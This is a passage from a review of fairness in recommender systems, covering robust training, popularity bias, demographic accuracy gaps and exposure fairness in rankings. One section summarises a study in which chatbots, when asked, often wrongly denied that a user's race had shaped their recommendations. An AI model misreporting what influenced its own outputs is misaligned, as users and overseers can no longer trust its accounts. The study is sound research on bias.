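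A group can lose accuracy even if it starts out the same size as the other. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of 1,000 that a single classifier could serve equally well. Small random differences in accuracy left one group slightly smaller, retraining then favoured the other, and on most runs the shrinking group rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds. They show mathematically that equal treatment is unstable when improving the model for one group makes it sufficiently worse for the other and users are sensitive enough to the difference. Zhang, Tekin and Khalili (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, found that a group can vanish from the data even while the system satisfies some fairness rules.

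These models assume that unhappy users leave and have nowhere useful to go. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) changes the second assumption by analysing several services that compete for users. People move to whichever service suits them better. In each stable outcome, all members of a subgroup use the same service, and the results are better than with one service for everyone. A lute-only app could therefore serve lute listeners well, if there are enough of them to support it. But *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) describes how competing services can become so specialized in their existing users that they serve new ones badly. Marginalized people may also have to keep using a poor service, for instance because every employer in town recruits through it. They would stay in the data, but their continued use would not be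 evidence that the service works for them.

### Training for the worst-off

One alternative to minimizing average loss is to minimize the loss of the worst-off group. This is simple to define when the data contain group labels, but often they don't. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore used distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model to do well even when its data are reweighted, within a set limit, in the least favourable way.

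The simplest version sorts people by loss and trains on the worst-served 10%. If a group makes up at least 10% of users, its average loss can't exceed the average for the worst-served 10%. Lowering the average for the worst-served 10% therefore limits the group's average loss, even when the group's members are unknown. Hashimoto and colleagues chose a version that ignores everyone whose loss is below a threshold and gives the rest more weight the further their loss is above it. In the example with the numbers −1 and 1, this version gives an answer close to 0.

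They also tested DRO on text autocompletion with 1,000 paid online workers, who retyped tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English. For the African-American English tweets, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 with DRO, and the proportion willing to keep using the system rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for Standard American English. This is some evidence that the training objective matters, but the researchers assigned the dialects regardless of how the workers wrote, and they calculated long-run departures from the survey answers instead of observing people leave a service.

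Later work found a serious weakness in DRO, which can't distinguish people who have a high loss because they belong to a neglected group from people who have one because their records are wrong. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, trained models on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending. DRO was erratic and did worse than ordinary training, even for the worst-off of four demographic groups. It became stable after they removed the 1,000 hardest of 5,049 cases, and deteriorated when they deliberately mislabelled a fifth of the remainder. They propose dropping a small fraction of the hardest cases at each training step and applying DRO to the rest.

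This improved the results, but the cases that the method drops could include the unusual people it is supposed to protect, such as those Treviranus describes, whose records analysts delete as noise. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025), the method also lacks a guarantee that training will settle on an answer, and it can fail even at estimating an average. In October 2026, *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) still described DRO without group labels as inherently vulnerable to outliers.

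DRO can have little effect on very large models. A network with more adjustable numbers than training examples can fit every example perfectly, so the worst-off group's training loss is already close to 0 and DRO has nothing left to reduce. The group still does badly on new data, because the model has seen too few examples like it. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, addressed this by stopping training early or penalizing large weights. With known groups, that raised accuracy for the worst-off group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, showed that for such large models, a broad class of methods that reweight the training data gives results close to those of ordinary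 average-loss training. The claim that a model "fits the majority first" therefore describes compact recommenders better than very large networks, where scarce data is the more likely cause of the gap.

In recommendation, the gains so far are small. Togashi and colleagues trained a recommender on the worst-served 30% of users and compared it with iALS, a strong standard method that minimizes average loss. The scores below measure recall, roughly the share of a user's hidden items that appear in the top 50 recommendations.

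| Dataset | Method | All users | Worst-served 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (20 million ratings) | iALS | 0.526 | 0.209 |
| MovieLens (20 million ratings) | Worst-served training | 0.531 | 0.215 |
| Million Song Dataset | iALS | 0.359 | 0.096 |
| Million Song Dataset | Worst-served training | 0.359 | 0.098 |

The change barely reduces average accuracy, which is a good reason to try it. But it closes only a tiny part of the gap between the worst-served users and everyone else, so training on average loss probably explains little of that gap in these datasets. Some of the gap must be due to chance, because the worst-served users are those with the lowest test scores, and they will include anyone whose few hidden items happened to be hard to guess.

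Whether the worst-off should have priority is also disputed. Hashimoto and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the least advantaged. They acknowledge that their method is open to the same objections as Rawls's theory, such as that it is extremely averse to risk. *Aligning Performance with Contribution* (2026) instead proposes tying the quality of users' recommendations to how much their data contribute to training the model. Under that standard, poor recommendations for a group with few members or sparse records could count as fair.

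Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) protects whoever has the highest loss, and Hashimoto and colleagues caution that these people may not belong to the groups that have suffered from historical and social bias. For this reason, they advise against using their method for loans, criminal justice or admissions. Finding out whether women, older people or any other particular group get worse recommendations requires data on who the users are.

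## Popularity bias and the quality of what users are recommended

Researchers have tested these ideas by grouping real users by taste or by traits such as age and gender, and comparing how well standard algorithms serve each group. They often examine whether the algorithms recommend popular items to people who don't want them. The answer depends partly on how researchers define "too popular".

### Too popular compared with what?

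One common definition of popularity bias is that a system recommends popular items more often than their popularity warrants, and another is that it recommends them more often than each user's taste warrants.

These definitions can give different results. Suppose a music service has 80 mainstream listeners with 100 plays each, 80% of which are hits, and 20 niche listeners with 300 plays each, 10% of which are hits. Hits make up half of the 14,000 plays. The service recommends ten songs to everyone.

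| | Hits in a mainstream listener's ten | Hits in a niche listener's ten | Hits' share of all recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix for everyone | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Mix matched to each listener's history | 8 | 1 | 66% |

If everyone is recommended the same mix, and hits make up the same share of it as they do of plays, there is no bias relative to popularity. But niche listeners get five times as many hits as they would if their recommendations matched their listening histories. If each listener's recommendations do match their history, there is no bias relative to taste, but hits make up 66% of all recommendations. That is more than their share of plays, because niche listeners play more music than others but get the same number of recommendations. For an argument about people with atypical tastes, the relevant comparison is with each user's taste.

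Schirmer and colleagues sort the existing measures into three kinds. Some measure how popular the recommended items are overall, some measure how unevenly a system spreads its recommendations over the catalogue, and some compare the popularity of a user's recommendations with that of the user's history. A common measure of the last kind is popularity lift:

popularity lift = (average popularity of recommended items − average popularity of items in the history) / average popularity of items in the history

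A lift of 0 means the two averages match, and a lift of 100% means the recommended items are on average twice as popular as those in the history. Because the formula uses only averages, it can miss large mismatches. Suppose half the songs in someone's history have 1,000 plays each and the other half have 10. The average is 505, so a list of songs with 505 plays each has a lift of 0, even though no song in the history has close to 505 plays. Schirmer and colleagues propose comparing the whole spread of popularity instead. They also criticize a measure that sorts items into low, medium and high popularity, because it can give the same score to a list that is too popular and one that is too obscure.

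Popularity lift also doesn't measure whether people like what they get. In the invented six-person service, the three pieces Ema has played have 5, 2 and 1 plays, an average of 2.67. Recommending Chart 2, which has 3 plays, gives a lift of 12.5%, while recommending Lute 3, which has 1, gives −62.5%. The chart song's lift is much closer to 0, but Ema wants Lute 3. A one-item list exaggerates the problem, but longer lists can have it too.

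### Do people with niche tastes get worse recommendations?

Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, studied about a million ratings of 3,900 films by 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They defined popular films as the 20% with the most ratings. Their "niche" users were the fifth of users with the smallest share of popular films in their histories, and more than half of the films these users had rated were not popular. For the "blockbuster-focused" fifth, who had the largest share, an average of more than 85% of the films they had rated were popular.

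Four collaborative filtering algorithms, tuned to similar accuracy, each recommended ten films per user. In every group, popular films made up a larger share of the recommendations than of the users' histories, and niche users had the largest popularity lift under every algorithm. Niche users had also rated the most films per person, yet their recommendations were the furthest from their tastes in terms of popularity.

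This result arises partly because lift is a percentage of each group's starting point, and niche users start low. Suppose everyone gets the same list of films, each rated by 40% of users on average. A group whose histories average 10% then has a lift of 300%, while a group whose histories average 30% has a lift of 33%. Even picking films at random would give niche users the highest lift. The finding therefore shows that the lists did not adapt enough to individual taste, which is a fault, but it doesn't show how much niche users disliked them. Abdollahpouri and colleagues left the relevance of the recommendations for later work.

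Accuracy is a more direct test. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (Kowald, 2025) brings together studies on music, films and anime. Each dataset has 3,000 users, split equally into groups with a low, medium or high inclination towards popular items. The table gives two algorithms' average error in predicting a user's ratings (or, for music, a preference score based on plays) and their popularity lift. One algorithm is based on similar users and the other is a form of matrix factorization.

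| Dataset and scale | Algorithm | Error: low / medium / high | Lift: low / medium / high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last.fm (1–1,000) | Similar users | 54.32 / 46.76 / 49.75 | 52% / 82% / 80% |
| Last.fm (1–1,000) | Matrix factorization | 42.47 / 34.03 / 41.14 | 10% / 17% / 33% |
| MovieLens (1–5) | Similar users | 0.80 / 0.75 / 0.72 | 64% / 37% / 20% |
| MovieLens (1–5) | Matrix factorization | 0.75 / 0.72 / 0.70 | 57% / 37% / 22% |
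| MyAnimeList (1–10) | Similar users | 1.37 / 1.34 / 1.31 | 74% / 22% / 8% |
| MyAnimeList (1–10) | Matrix factorization | 1.01 / 0.97 / 0.95 | 87% / 35% / 13% |

The group with the least interest in popular items had the largest error in all six comparisons. The genres it was recommended also differed most from those in its history. But its error was only 3% to 11% larger than that of the group with the most popular tastes, a difference of less than a tenth of a star for films. On Last.fm, the medium group had the smallest error, so accuracy did not steadily improve as tastes became more popular.

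The lift follows the expected pattern for films and anime but not for music. Kowald attributes the exception to people playing the same music repeatedly, while the formula counts each artist only once. Someone who has played one famous band 900 times and nine obscure acts once each would appear to strongly prefer obscure music.

### How the design of a test can decide its result

An earlier music study by Kowald and two co-authors found that every algorithm recommended popular artists more often, with no clear difference between groups of listeners. Studies of films and books found that only some algorithms favored popular items, and that niche users had the largest popularity lift. In *Reproducing Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Daniil, Cuper and colleagues (2024) reran the comparisons with eleven collaborative filtering algorithms on all three datasets.

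They traced much of the disagreement to differences in which items an algorithm could recommend during the test. All three studies hid a fifth of the ratings and trained the algorithms on the rest. In the music study, an algorithm could recommend to each user only items from that user's hidden ratings. If a user has eight hidden items and the list has ten places, all eight will appear on the list whatever the algorithm does. Popular items are in more users' hidden ratings, so they will appear on more lists. In the film study, an algorithm could recommend anything the user had not rated in the training data, which is closer to what a real service does.

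The next table shows the correlation between how many users had rated an item and how often an algorithm recommended it, averaged across the eleven algorithms. A correlation of 1 would mean that recommendations rise in a straight line with popularity, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship.

| Dataset | Only the user's hidden items allowed | Any item not in the user's training data allowed |
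|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Last.fm (music) | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Book-Crossing (books) | 0.92 | 0.39 |

For one algorithm on MovieLens, the correlation falls from 0.80 to −0.05. The trained model is the same in both tests, so most of the apparent popularity bias in the restricted test comes from the restriction. At least some of the research that Kowald summarizes used the restricted test. This is a reason to trust that research's error figures more than its findings about how often algorithms recommend popular items, because errors in predicted ratings can only be measured on items that the user has rated.

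Daniil and colleagues also compared groups of Last.fm listeners, with niche and blockbuster-focused listeners defined as in the film study. These are the results for six of the algorithms in the more realistic test.

| Algorithm | Lift, niche | Lift, blockbuster | nDCG, niche | nDCG, blockbuster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian personalized ranking | 580.6% | 214.0% | 0.236 | 0.479 |
| Neural matrix factorization | 382.6% | 138.1% | 0.279 | 0.550 |
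| Poisson factorization | 120.4% | 86.8% | 0.389 | 0.544 |
| Variational autoencoder | 118.6% | 133.4% | 0.448 | 0.594 |
| Weighted matrix factorization | −8.2% | −19.5% | 0.307 | 0.282 |
| Similar users | −57.9% | −87.3% | 0.010 | 0.002 |

The first four algorithms give niche listeners clearly worse recommendations than they give blockbuster-focused listeners. This supports step 2 (that systems fitted to do well on average serve atypical people worse) much more strongly than the small differences in rating error do, because users see lists, not predicted ratings.

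But popularity lift is a poor guide to who gets good recommendations. The variational autoencoder (a type of neural network) more than doubles the average popularity of what niche listeners are recommended, yet it is more accurate for them than any other algorithm in the table. Weighted matrix factorization hardly changes the average popularity and treats the two groups about equally, but it is less accurate for niche listeners than the autoencoder. Recommending from similar users produces very obscure lists that are almost useless to everyone. So a service that only reduced popularity lift, or even the gap between groups, could leave niche listeners worse off.

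The results also depend on how researchers divide users. With Poisson factorization, niche listeners have the higher lift (120.4% against 86.8%) when researchers divide users by how many popular artists they play within the dataset. They have the lower lift (65.5% against 121.7%) when the division is by how closely users' listening matches that of Last.fm's much larger user base.

Daniil and colleagues ran the algorithms with default settings, which a real service would tune, and they acknowledge that tuning might change the results. They also dropped artists with fewer than 20 listeners to make the computation feasible, which cut the Last.fm catalogue from 352,805 artists to 12,690. That removed most of the long tail, where one would expect to find the most unusual tastes.

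### Are the users who lose marginalized?

None of these comparisons covers who the niche users are. Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, grouped users by age and gender and found differences in recommendation accuracy in two datasets from different domains. The differences only sometimes tracked the size of the group, which suggests that being outnumbered is not the whole explanation.

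*Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* repeated and extended this work with 358,868 Last.fm users and the 6,040 MovieLens users. Accuracy, measured by nDCG, was lower for women than for men and fell with age. It was higher for people from countries with more users in the data. The researchers found no such trend for national wealth, which they used as a proxy for marginalization. Some results differed with other accuracy scores.

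The comparison of countries is an attempt to separate being rare in the data from being marginalized, and only rarity was associated with worse recommendations. This fits the theory about statistical minorities better than the full argument. But national wealth is a crude proxy for marginalization. Last.fm users in poor countries needed a computer and an internet connection, so many of them may have been well off by local standards. A national average also doesn't identify members of persecuted minorities in rich countries. The lack of a trend with national wealth therefore isn't good evidence that recommenders serve marginalized people as well as everyone else.

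The result for women fits the full argument better, since women have less power than men in many societies. But women are also a statistical minority on MovieLens. *The Impact of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) reports that only about 28% of MovieLens users are female. So the lower accuracy could come from their small numbers, their position in society or some other difference between the groups. The size of a difference also matters, because with more than 350,000 users, even a difference too small for anyone to notice can be statistically significant.

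How much people used the service predicted the accuracy of their recommendations better than any demographic trait did. This makes sense because a longer record gives the system more evidence about a person's taste, as in Haupt's model of noisy signals. Usage also differed between demographic groups, so it may account for part of the gaps between them.

Even then, the gaps could be harmful. Women might listen less because they have less free time, or because the recommendations were poor to begin with. In either case, a researcher who compared only women and men with equal usage would remove part of the disadvantage the study was meant to find. But women might instead use a different service more, and then their lower usage of this one would be weak evidence about their position in society.

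The way researchers score recommendations can also account for part of a link between usage and accuracy. When they hide a fixed share of each user's record for testing, heavy users have more hidden items for the algorithm to find. Suppose an algorithm recommends ten songs at random from a catalogue of 1,000. Its average nDCG is 0.01 for a user with 10 hidden songs and 0.10 for a user with 100, although it uses no information about either user.

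In this study, recommendations were more accurate for Last.fm users with very popular or very unpopular tastes than for those in between. This is a problem for step 2, though Daniil and colleagues found the opposite for several algorithms on a different Last.fm sample. Users with niche tastes may get accurate recommendations where they have long histories, as they did on MovieLens, or where enough other people share their taste.

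### Children, a minority that does well

Ungruh and colleagues studied children, who make up a small part of most datasets. Their main test used 18,065 Last.fm users, of whom 1,215 were aged 16 or younger. They trained the algorithms on listening from June to August 2013 and tested them on listening from October, with a catalogue of 159,900 songs. All of the nDCG scores are low because it is hard to predict which of so many songs people will play later.

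| Algorithm | Children (12–16) | Ages 17–29 | Ages 30–65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same popular songs for everyone | 0.0061 | 0.0055 | 0.0052 |
| Graph-based | 0.0146 | 0.0129 | 0.0104 |
| Matrix factorization (iALS) | 0.0269 | 0.0185 | 0.0174 |

Children had the highest score in every row, though on this measure their advantage over 17- to 29-year-olds was statistically significant only for matrix factorization, where their score was 45% higher. Older adults had the lowest scores, which is consistent with the earlier finding about age.

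Children received good recommendations even though they were a small group with different tastes. Across Last.fm as a whole, the share of their listening that went to rap, punk, jazz, country and seven other genres differed significantly from that of 17- to 29-year-olds. Ungruh and colleagues think that children were easier to serve because they tended to play more popular songs.

Ungruh and colleagues also trained the algorithms on children's data alone, which should have improved children's recommendations if adults' listening had been obscuring their tastes. For matrix factorization, accuracy hardly changed (0.0270), although the recommended genres matched children's histories somewhat better. For the graph-based algorithm, accuracy fell from 0.0146 to 0.0026. Adults' data apparently helped children more than it harmed them, because it contained information about songs that children also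 liked.

It is unclear how far this generalizes. Before the test, the researchers removed songs with fewer than ten interactions, which may have removed some of the children's more distinctive choices. The Last.fm dataset is also no longer publicly available, so other researchers can't easily repeat the analysis. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a recommendation is suitable for a child. *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to other collections of films, music and books. Some differences between age groups held across domains, while others were specific to one dataset.

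### Chatbots and the user's race

A collaborative filtering system often has no record of a user's race, but people who ask a chatbot for recommendations may reveal it on purpose or by accident. In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues tested seven chatbots with about 120,000 invented requests. In some, a high school student gave their grades and preferences and asked which universities to consider. In others, a recent graduate asked where to live in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago.

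Some requests gave no hint of race. Others used features of a dialect, or mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as a sport or a club. The most explicit asked the chatbot to keep the user's race in mind. For each request, the researchers looked up the share of people at the recommended universities or in the recommended neighbourhoods who were of the user's race. These are the averages for universities recommended by GPT-4o, one of the seven.

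| What the request revealed | Black users | Hispanic users | Asian users | White users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.4% | 13.0% | 3.9% | 77.6% |
| Dialect | 9.5% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 78.0% |
| An associated activity or group | 14.0% | 14.5% | 4.3% | 80.3% |
| Race, stated outright | 27.6% | 35.1% | 7.9% | 79.7% |

The chatbots' recommendations changed a lot when users stated their race, unless they were White. When Black students did so, the average share of Black students at the universities recommended to them rose from 7–11% to 23–35% across the seven chatbots. Dialect alone had little effect. Mentioning an activity or group associated with the user's race had more, especially on housing recommendations. When Black users mentioned one, the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods GPT-4o recommended rose from 12.5% to 19.7%.

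When the requests differed only in dialect, the chatbots' explanations also changed, putting more emphasis on lenient admissions for Hispanic students and on opportunities to work for Black students.

The researchers then asked the chatbots whether the user's race had influenced the recommendations, and the answer was often wrong. In the conversations where GPT-4o answered no, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to Black users were still 15.9% Black on average, compared with 12.5% when the request gave no hint of race.

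White users got much the same recommendations whether they mentioned race or not, because the default answers already resembled those for White users. Other users got different recommendations only if they revealed their race, and might get them without having asked. But it isn't clear that these recommendations were worse. A Black student who mentions being Black may well want to hear about historically Black universities. Another may mention a club in passing and never hear about a university that would have suited them better. Kantharuban and colleagues used invented requests, so no real users could say which recommendations they preferred. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested in February 2025, so the numbers may not apply to current chatbots.

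Researchers have to study popularity bias in language models separately from racial bias, because recommendations that change with a user's race can be popular or obscure. Kantharuban and colleagues noticed that, without details about the user, the chatbots kept recommending the same generic options. Even when told the user's race, some chatbots recommended a very narrow set of places. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users contained only 7.8% of the Black residents of the three cities studied, while those from Gemini 1.5 Pro contained over half.

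The study did not include a collaborative filtering system, so it does not establish whether language models are more or less popularity-biased than collaborative filtering. Fedorova and colleagues' small language model favoured popular books, but it had learned from reading records that were already skewed towards popular books. A fair comparison would give both kinds of system the same catalogue and users, and check the popularity and accuracy of each list against the user's taste. The answer might also vary by domain, because a general chatbot learns largely from what people write about, and music can be much discussed but rarely played.

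### What offline tests can miss

Apart from the chatbot study, all of these results come from offline tests, in which researchers score algorithms on past records without showing anyone a new recommendation. The MovieLens ratings come from people who joined the site in 2000, long before streaming changed how people find films. The gender comparisons include only women and men, so they can't show how well recommenders serve non-binary people.

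A deeper problem is that the hidden items are a biased sample of what people would enjoy, because people come across popular things more often. Suppose a listener would enjoy ten hits and ten obscure pieces equally, but has found eight of the hits and only two of the obscure pieces, and all ten are in the hidden data. An algorithm that recommends the ten hits gets eight right, while one that recommends the ten obscure pieces gets two, even though the listener would have enjoyed both lists equally and would probably have discovered more from the obscure one.

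People tend to rate things they like, so high ratings are over-represented. Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, found that high ratings were also concentrated on popular items in the four datasets they studied. Algorithms that learn from ratings are therefore likely to favour these items, both because many people have rated them and because the ratings are high.

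To separate the two, Mansoury and colleagues changed the top ratings of the most popular items to the lowest possible rating, kept the number of ratings per item the same, and retrained an algorithm. As they altered the ratings of more items, the algorithm recommended a wider range of items, including more from the long tail, so the high ratings had contributed to the dominance of popular items. Measured accuracy fell, but Mansoury and colleagues point out that this may not be a real loss, because the hidden data are also biased towards popular items. Some of the loss probably was real, since the altered data contained the lowest rating for films people had loved, but the test can't show how much.

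This makes comparisons between groups harder to interpret, and the error can go in either direction. If a service has rarely shown people the niche items they would like, their records will contain mostly popular items, and a list of popular items will look better for them than it is. If they have found some niche items but would enjoy many others, good recommendations of those others will count as mistakes, and the service will look worse than it is. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking people what they think of randomly selected items, although with a large catalogue, many of those would be items a given person doesn't want.

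## What exposure is and when its distribution is unfair

Under the four-step argument, a recommender serves providers badly if their items get less exposure than users' interest in them justifies. Testing this requires a measure of exposure, a measure of interest, and a standard for how exposure should depend on interest, and researchers disagree about all three.

### From position to exposure

People pay more attention to the top of a list than to the bottom, a tendency called position bias. Researchers therefore give each position a weight, often 1/log₂(1 + rank), the same discount as in nDCG. The first six positions get weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36. If a system always shows the same list, an item's exposure is the weight of its position. If the system varies the order, exposure is an average:

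exposure of item i = Σⱼ (probability that i is in position j) × (weight of position j)

A provider's exposure is the total, or sometimes the average, over its items and over all users' lists.

The logarithmic weight is a convention, and other papers model exposure differently. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines position bias as the share of users who examine a position, which researchers can measure by tracking people's eyes or estimate by swapping items. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) uses a model in which a user moves on from each position to the next with a fixed probability, set at one half. In *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021), which describes a shared test of document search systems, readers may also stop once they find something useful, so a document's exposure depends on which documents are above it. *Fairness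 of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) presents a method that avoids rankings whose exposure is unknown. Earlier methods assumed that researchers could estimate the exposure in every possible ranking.

### How a small difference in merit becomes a large one

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives the standard example, in which a website ranks six applicants for a software engineering job. Each applicant's relevance is the share of employers who would find them suitable. The three men have relevances of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, and the three women 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77. Sorting by relevance gives employers the best possible list and puts all the men above all the women.

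The men's average exposure is (1 + 0.63 + 0.50)/3, or 0.71. The women's is (0.43 + 0.39 + 0.36)/3, or 0.39. The women are 4% less relevant on average but get 45% less exposure. (The paper prints slightly different relevances in different places and puts the gap at 30%. The relevances above reproduce its calculated results, and its weights give 45%.)

The size of the gap depends heavily on the browsing model. If half of the people at each position go on to the next, the averages are 0.58 and 0.07, and the women get 88% less exposure.

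Training can make this worse. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes an experiment on ranking experts in which the training data contained correct judgements of expertise but placed the privileged group first in ties. A model given each person's group as an input ranked every expert from the other group at the bottom.

### Five standards

Group fairness sets requirements for how benefits compare between groups, such as women and men. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar individuals or items similarly. The table sets out five standards for exposure, where E is a group's average exposure and M is its average merit. Researchers usually measure merit by relevance.

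| Standard | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equal exposure for groups | E(group 1) = E(group 2) |
| Exposure in proportion to merit | E(group 1)/M(group 1) = E(group 2)/M(group 2) |
| Attention evened out over many rankings | Total attention divided by total relevance, over all rankings, is the same for every item |
| Equal expected exposure | For a given request, items of the same relevance get the same average exposure |
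| Priority to the worst off | Maximize (1 − λ) Σ f(user's benefit) + λ Σ f(item's exposure), where f has diminishing returns |

Equal exposure for groups is attractive when nobody can trust the merit scores. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) suggests equal attention for rankings that may be biased in ways nobody can confidently correct, and for lists such as the candidates in an election. In the job example, mixing two orderings in the right proportions equalizes the groups' exposure and lowers the quality of the list for employers by only 0.4%.

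But this standard ignores relevance. Singh and Joachims point out that if the women's relevances were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the standard would still require the same two orderings. The loss of quality would then be about 21%, and roughly every second applicant would be unsuitable. It is also unclear whether the standard should apply when the protected group gets more exposure than the other group. *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking* (2018) penalizes a system only when the protected group gets less.

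If every item gets equal exposure, providers can gain more by listing the same item several times. Suppose two sellers each list two similar products, and each product gets a quarter of the exposure. If one seller lists both products again under new names as well, that seller has four of the six listings and gets two thirds of the exposure. *Fair ranking* (2022), a critical review, warns of such incentives. It also gives an example in which 20% of the people who visit a product's page move on to similar products shown there, so equal exposure in the recommendations ends up unequal. Timing also matters, because a news agency gains less from exposure that arrives after readers have lost interest in the story.

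Making exposure proportional to merit would give the men an average exposure of 0.56 and the women 0.54. A slightly better applicant would get slightly more attention, but not most of it. Singh and Joachims also apply the idea to image searches for "CEO", where people may treat the results as a sample of real chief executives. Sorting by relevance can fill the top of the page with men even if the relevance scores reflect the true proportion of women.

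In *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, Saito and Joachims (2022) ask why exposure should be proportional to merit and not, for instance, to merit squared, and they find no principled justification for any such rule. The choice hardly matters for the six applicants, but two songs with merits of 0.8 and 0.2 would get exposure in a ratio of 4 to 1 under the first rule and 16 to 1 under the second.

They also argue that providers care about exposure mainly for what it brings them. A job site could show men for high-paying jobs and women for low-paying ones while giving both groups equal exposure. The first three rows below adapt their worked example to songs. A service shows each of two listeners one song. Listener 1 would play song A with probability 0.8 and song B with probability 0.3. Listener 2 would play song A with probability 0.5 and song B with probability 0.4.

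| Policy | Exposure of A and B | Expected plays of A and B | Total plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show the likelier song | 2.0 and 0 | 1.30 and 0 | 1.30 |
| Exposure in proportion to merit | 1.3 and 0.7 | 0.95 and 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Choose at random | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.65 and 0.35 | 1.00 |
| A to listener 1, B to listener 2 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.80 and 0.40 | 1.20 |

Proportional exposure leaves song B with fewer plays than random choice would. B would also get more plays, 0.42, if it had A's share of exposure to the two listeners. Saito and Joachims propose that no item should do worse than it would under random ranking, and that none should do better if given another item's positions. The policy in the last row meets both conditions and serves the listeners almost as well as proportional exposure does.

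A single list can rarely be fair, because two equally good items can't share a position, so Biega and colleagues add up attention and relevance over many lists. Suppose a service repeatedly ranks two songs with relevances of 0.51 and 0.49. If the more relevant song always comes first, it gets 61% of the attention. To lower that to 51%, to match its relevance, the service should put it first in about 54 of every 100 lists.

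The target can be impossible to meet. If two songs have relevances of 0.8 and 0.2, the more relevant one deserves 80% of the attention, but it gets only 61% even if it is always ranked first. Rampisela lists this kind of problem, "non-realisability", among the flaws of common fairness measures. Diaz and colleagues object that a system can make up an item's shortfall by showing it to the wrong people. For example, it might make up for a lutenist's lack of attention by recommending them to fans of chart music. Biega and colleagues limit how much quality any one list may lose, which restricts this but doesn't prevent it.

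Diaz and colleagues instead apply their standard to each request separately. Suppose Ema would like two lute pieces equally and a chart song less, and the weights of the three positions are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The ideal is to put the lute pieces first in random order, which gives them an average exposure of 0.75 each and the chart song 0.25. Unfairness is the sum of the squared differences between the average exposures and these targets. A fixed order with the lute pieces on top scores 0.125. Shuffling all three pieces scores 0.167, which is worse, because it takes exposure away from the pieces Ema would like most.

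This standard depends on how finely the system grades relevance. No two of the six job applicants have exactly the same relevance, so ranking all the men above all the women satisfies the standard. If the site rounded relevance to one decimal place, all six would tie at 0.8, and the standard would require each to get an average exposure of 0.55. Diaz and colleagues caution that if relevance grades are lower for underrepresented groups, their standard will give those groups too little exposure.

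*Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) gives priority to the worst off. Its formula applies a function f to each provider's exposure and adds up the results. If f is the logarithm, raising one provider's exposure from 2 to 3 adds 0.41 to the total, while raising another's from 20 to 21 adds only 0.05. The formula also counts users' benefit, and a weight λ sets the balance between users and providers. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) has the same aim but uses a different family of formulas.

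One argument for this approach is that it always makes the worst off better off when this is possible without an overall loss. Exposure in proportion to merit can miss such improvements. Do and colleagues construct cases in which proportional exposure benefits users less than their own method does and also spreads exposure less evenly. In the extreme, users' total benefit is five sixths of what it is under Do and colleagues' method.

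But giving strong priority to the worst-off can greatly reduce the total benefit. In a test on matching people who might follow each other on Twitter, where every user is also an item, the strongest setting raised the benefit to the worst-off tenth from 120 to 280 but cut the total for everyone from about 17,000 to 6,400. The least exposed provider may also not be marginalized, since it could be a little-known subsidiary of a large record label.

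### Inequality between providers and between groups

Many studies summarize exposure with the Gini index, which is the average difference between two providers' exposures divided by twice the mean. It is 0 if all providers get the same exposure and approaches 1 if one provider in a large market gets all of it.

Suppose ten providers have exposures of 40, 20, 10, 8, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2. The Gini index is 0.51 regardless of which providers are marginalized. If two of them are, and they have exposures of 8 and 2, their group gets 10% of the total. If they have 20 and 10, it gets 30%, although they are only a fifth of the providers. So a high Gini index isn't evidence that marginalized providers get less than their share, and a method that lowers it may not help them. Exposure can also be equal between groups but unequal within them. Singh and Joachims note that their group rules still allow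 exposure to drop steeply from the first man to the third.

The generalized entropy index can separate the two. For n providers, where eᵢ is one provider's exposure and ē is the mean, it is

GEI(α) = 1/(nα(α − 1)) × Σᵢ [(eᵢ/ē)^α − 1]

for any α except 0 and 1, which have their own formulas. When α = 1, the index is the average of (eᵢ/ē) × ln(eᵢ/ē). Lower values of α make the index more sensitive to providers with very little exposure, and higher values to concentration at the top.

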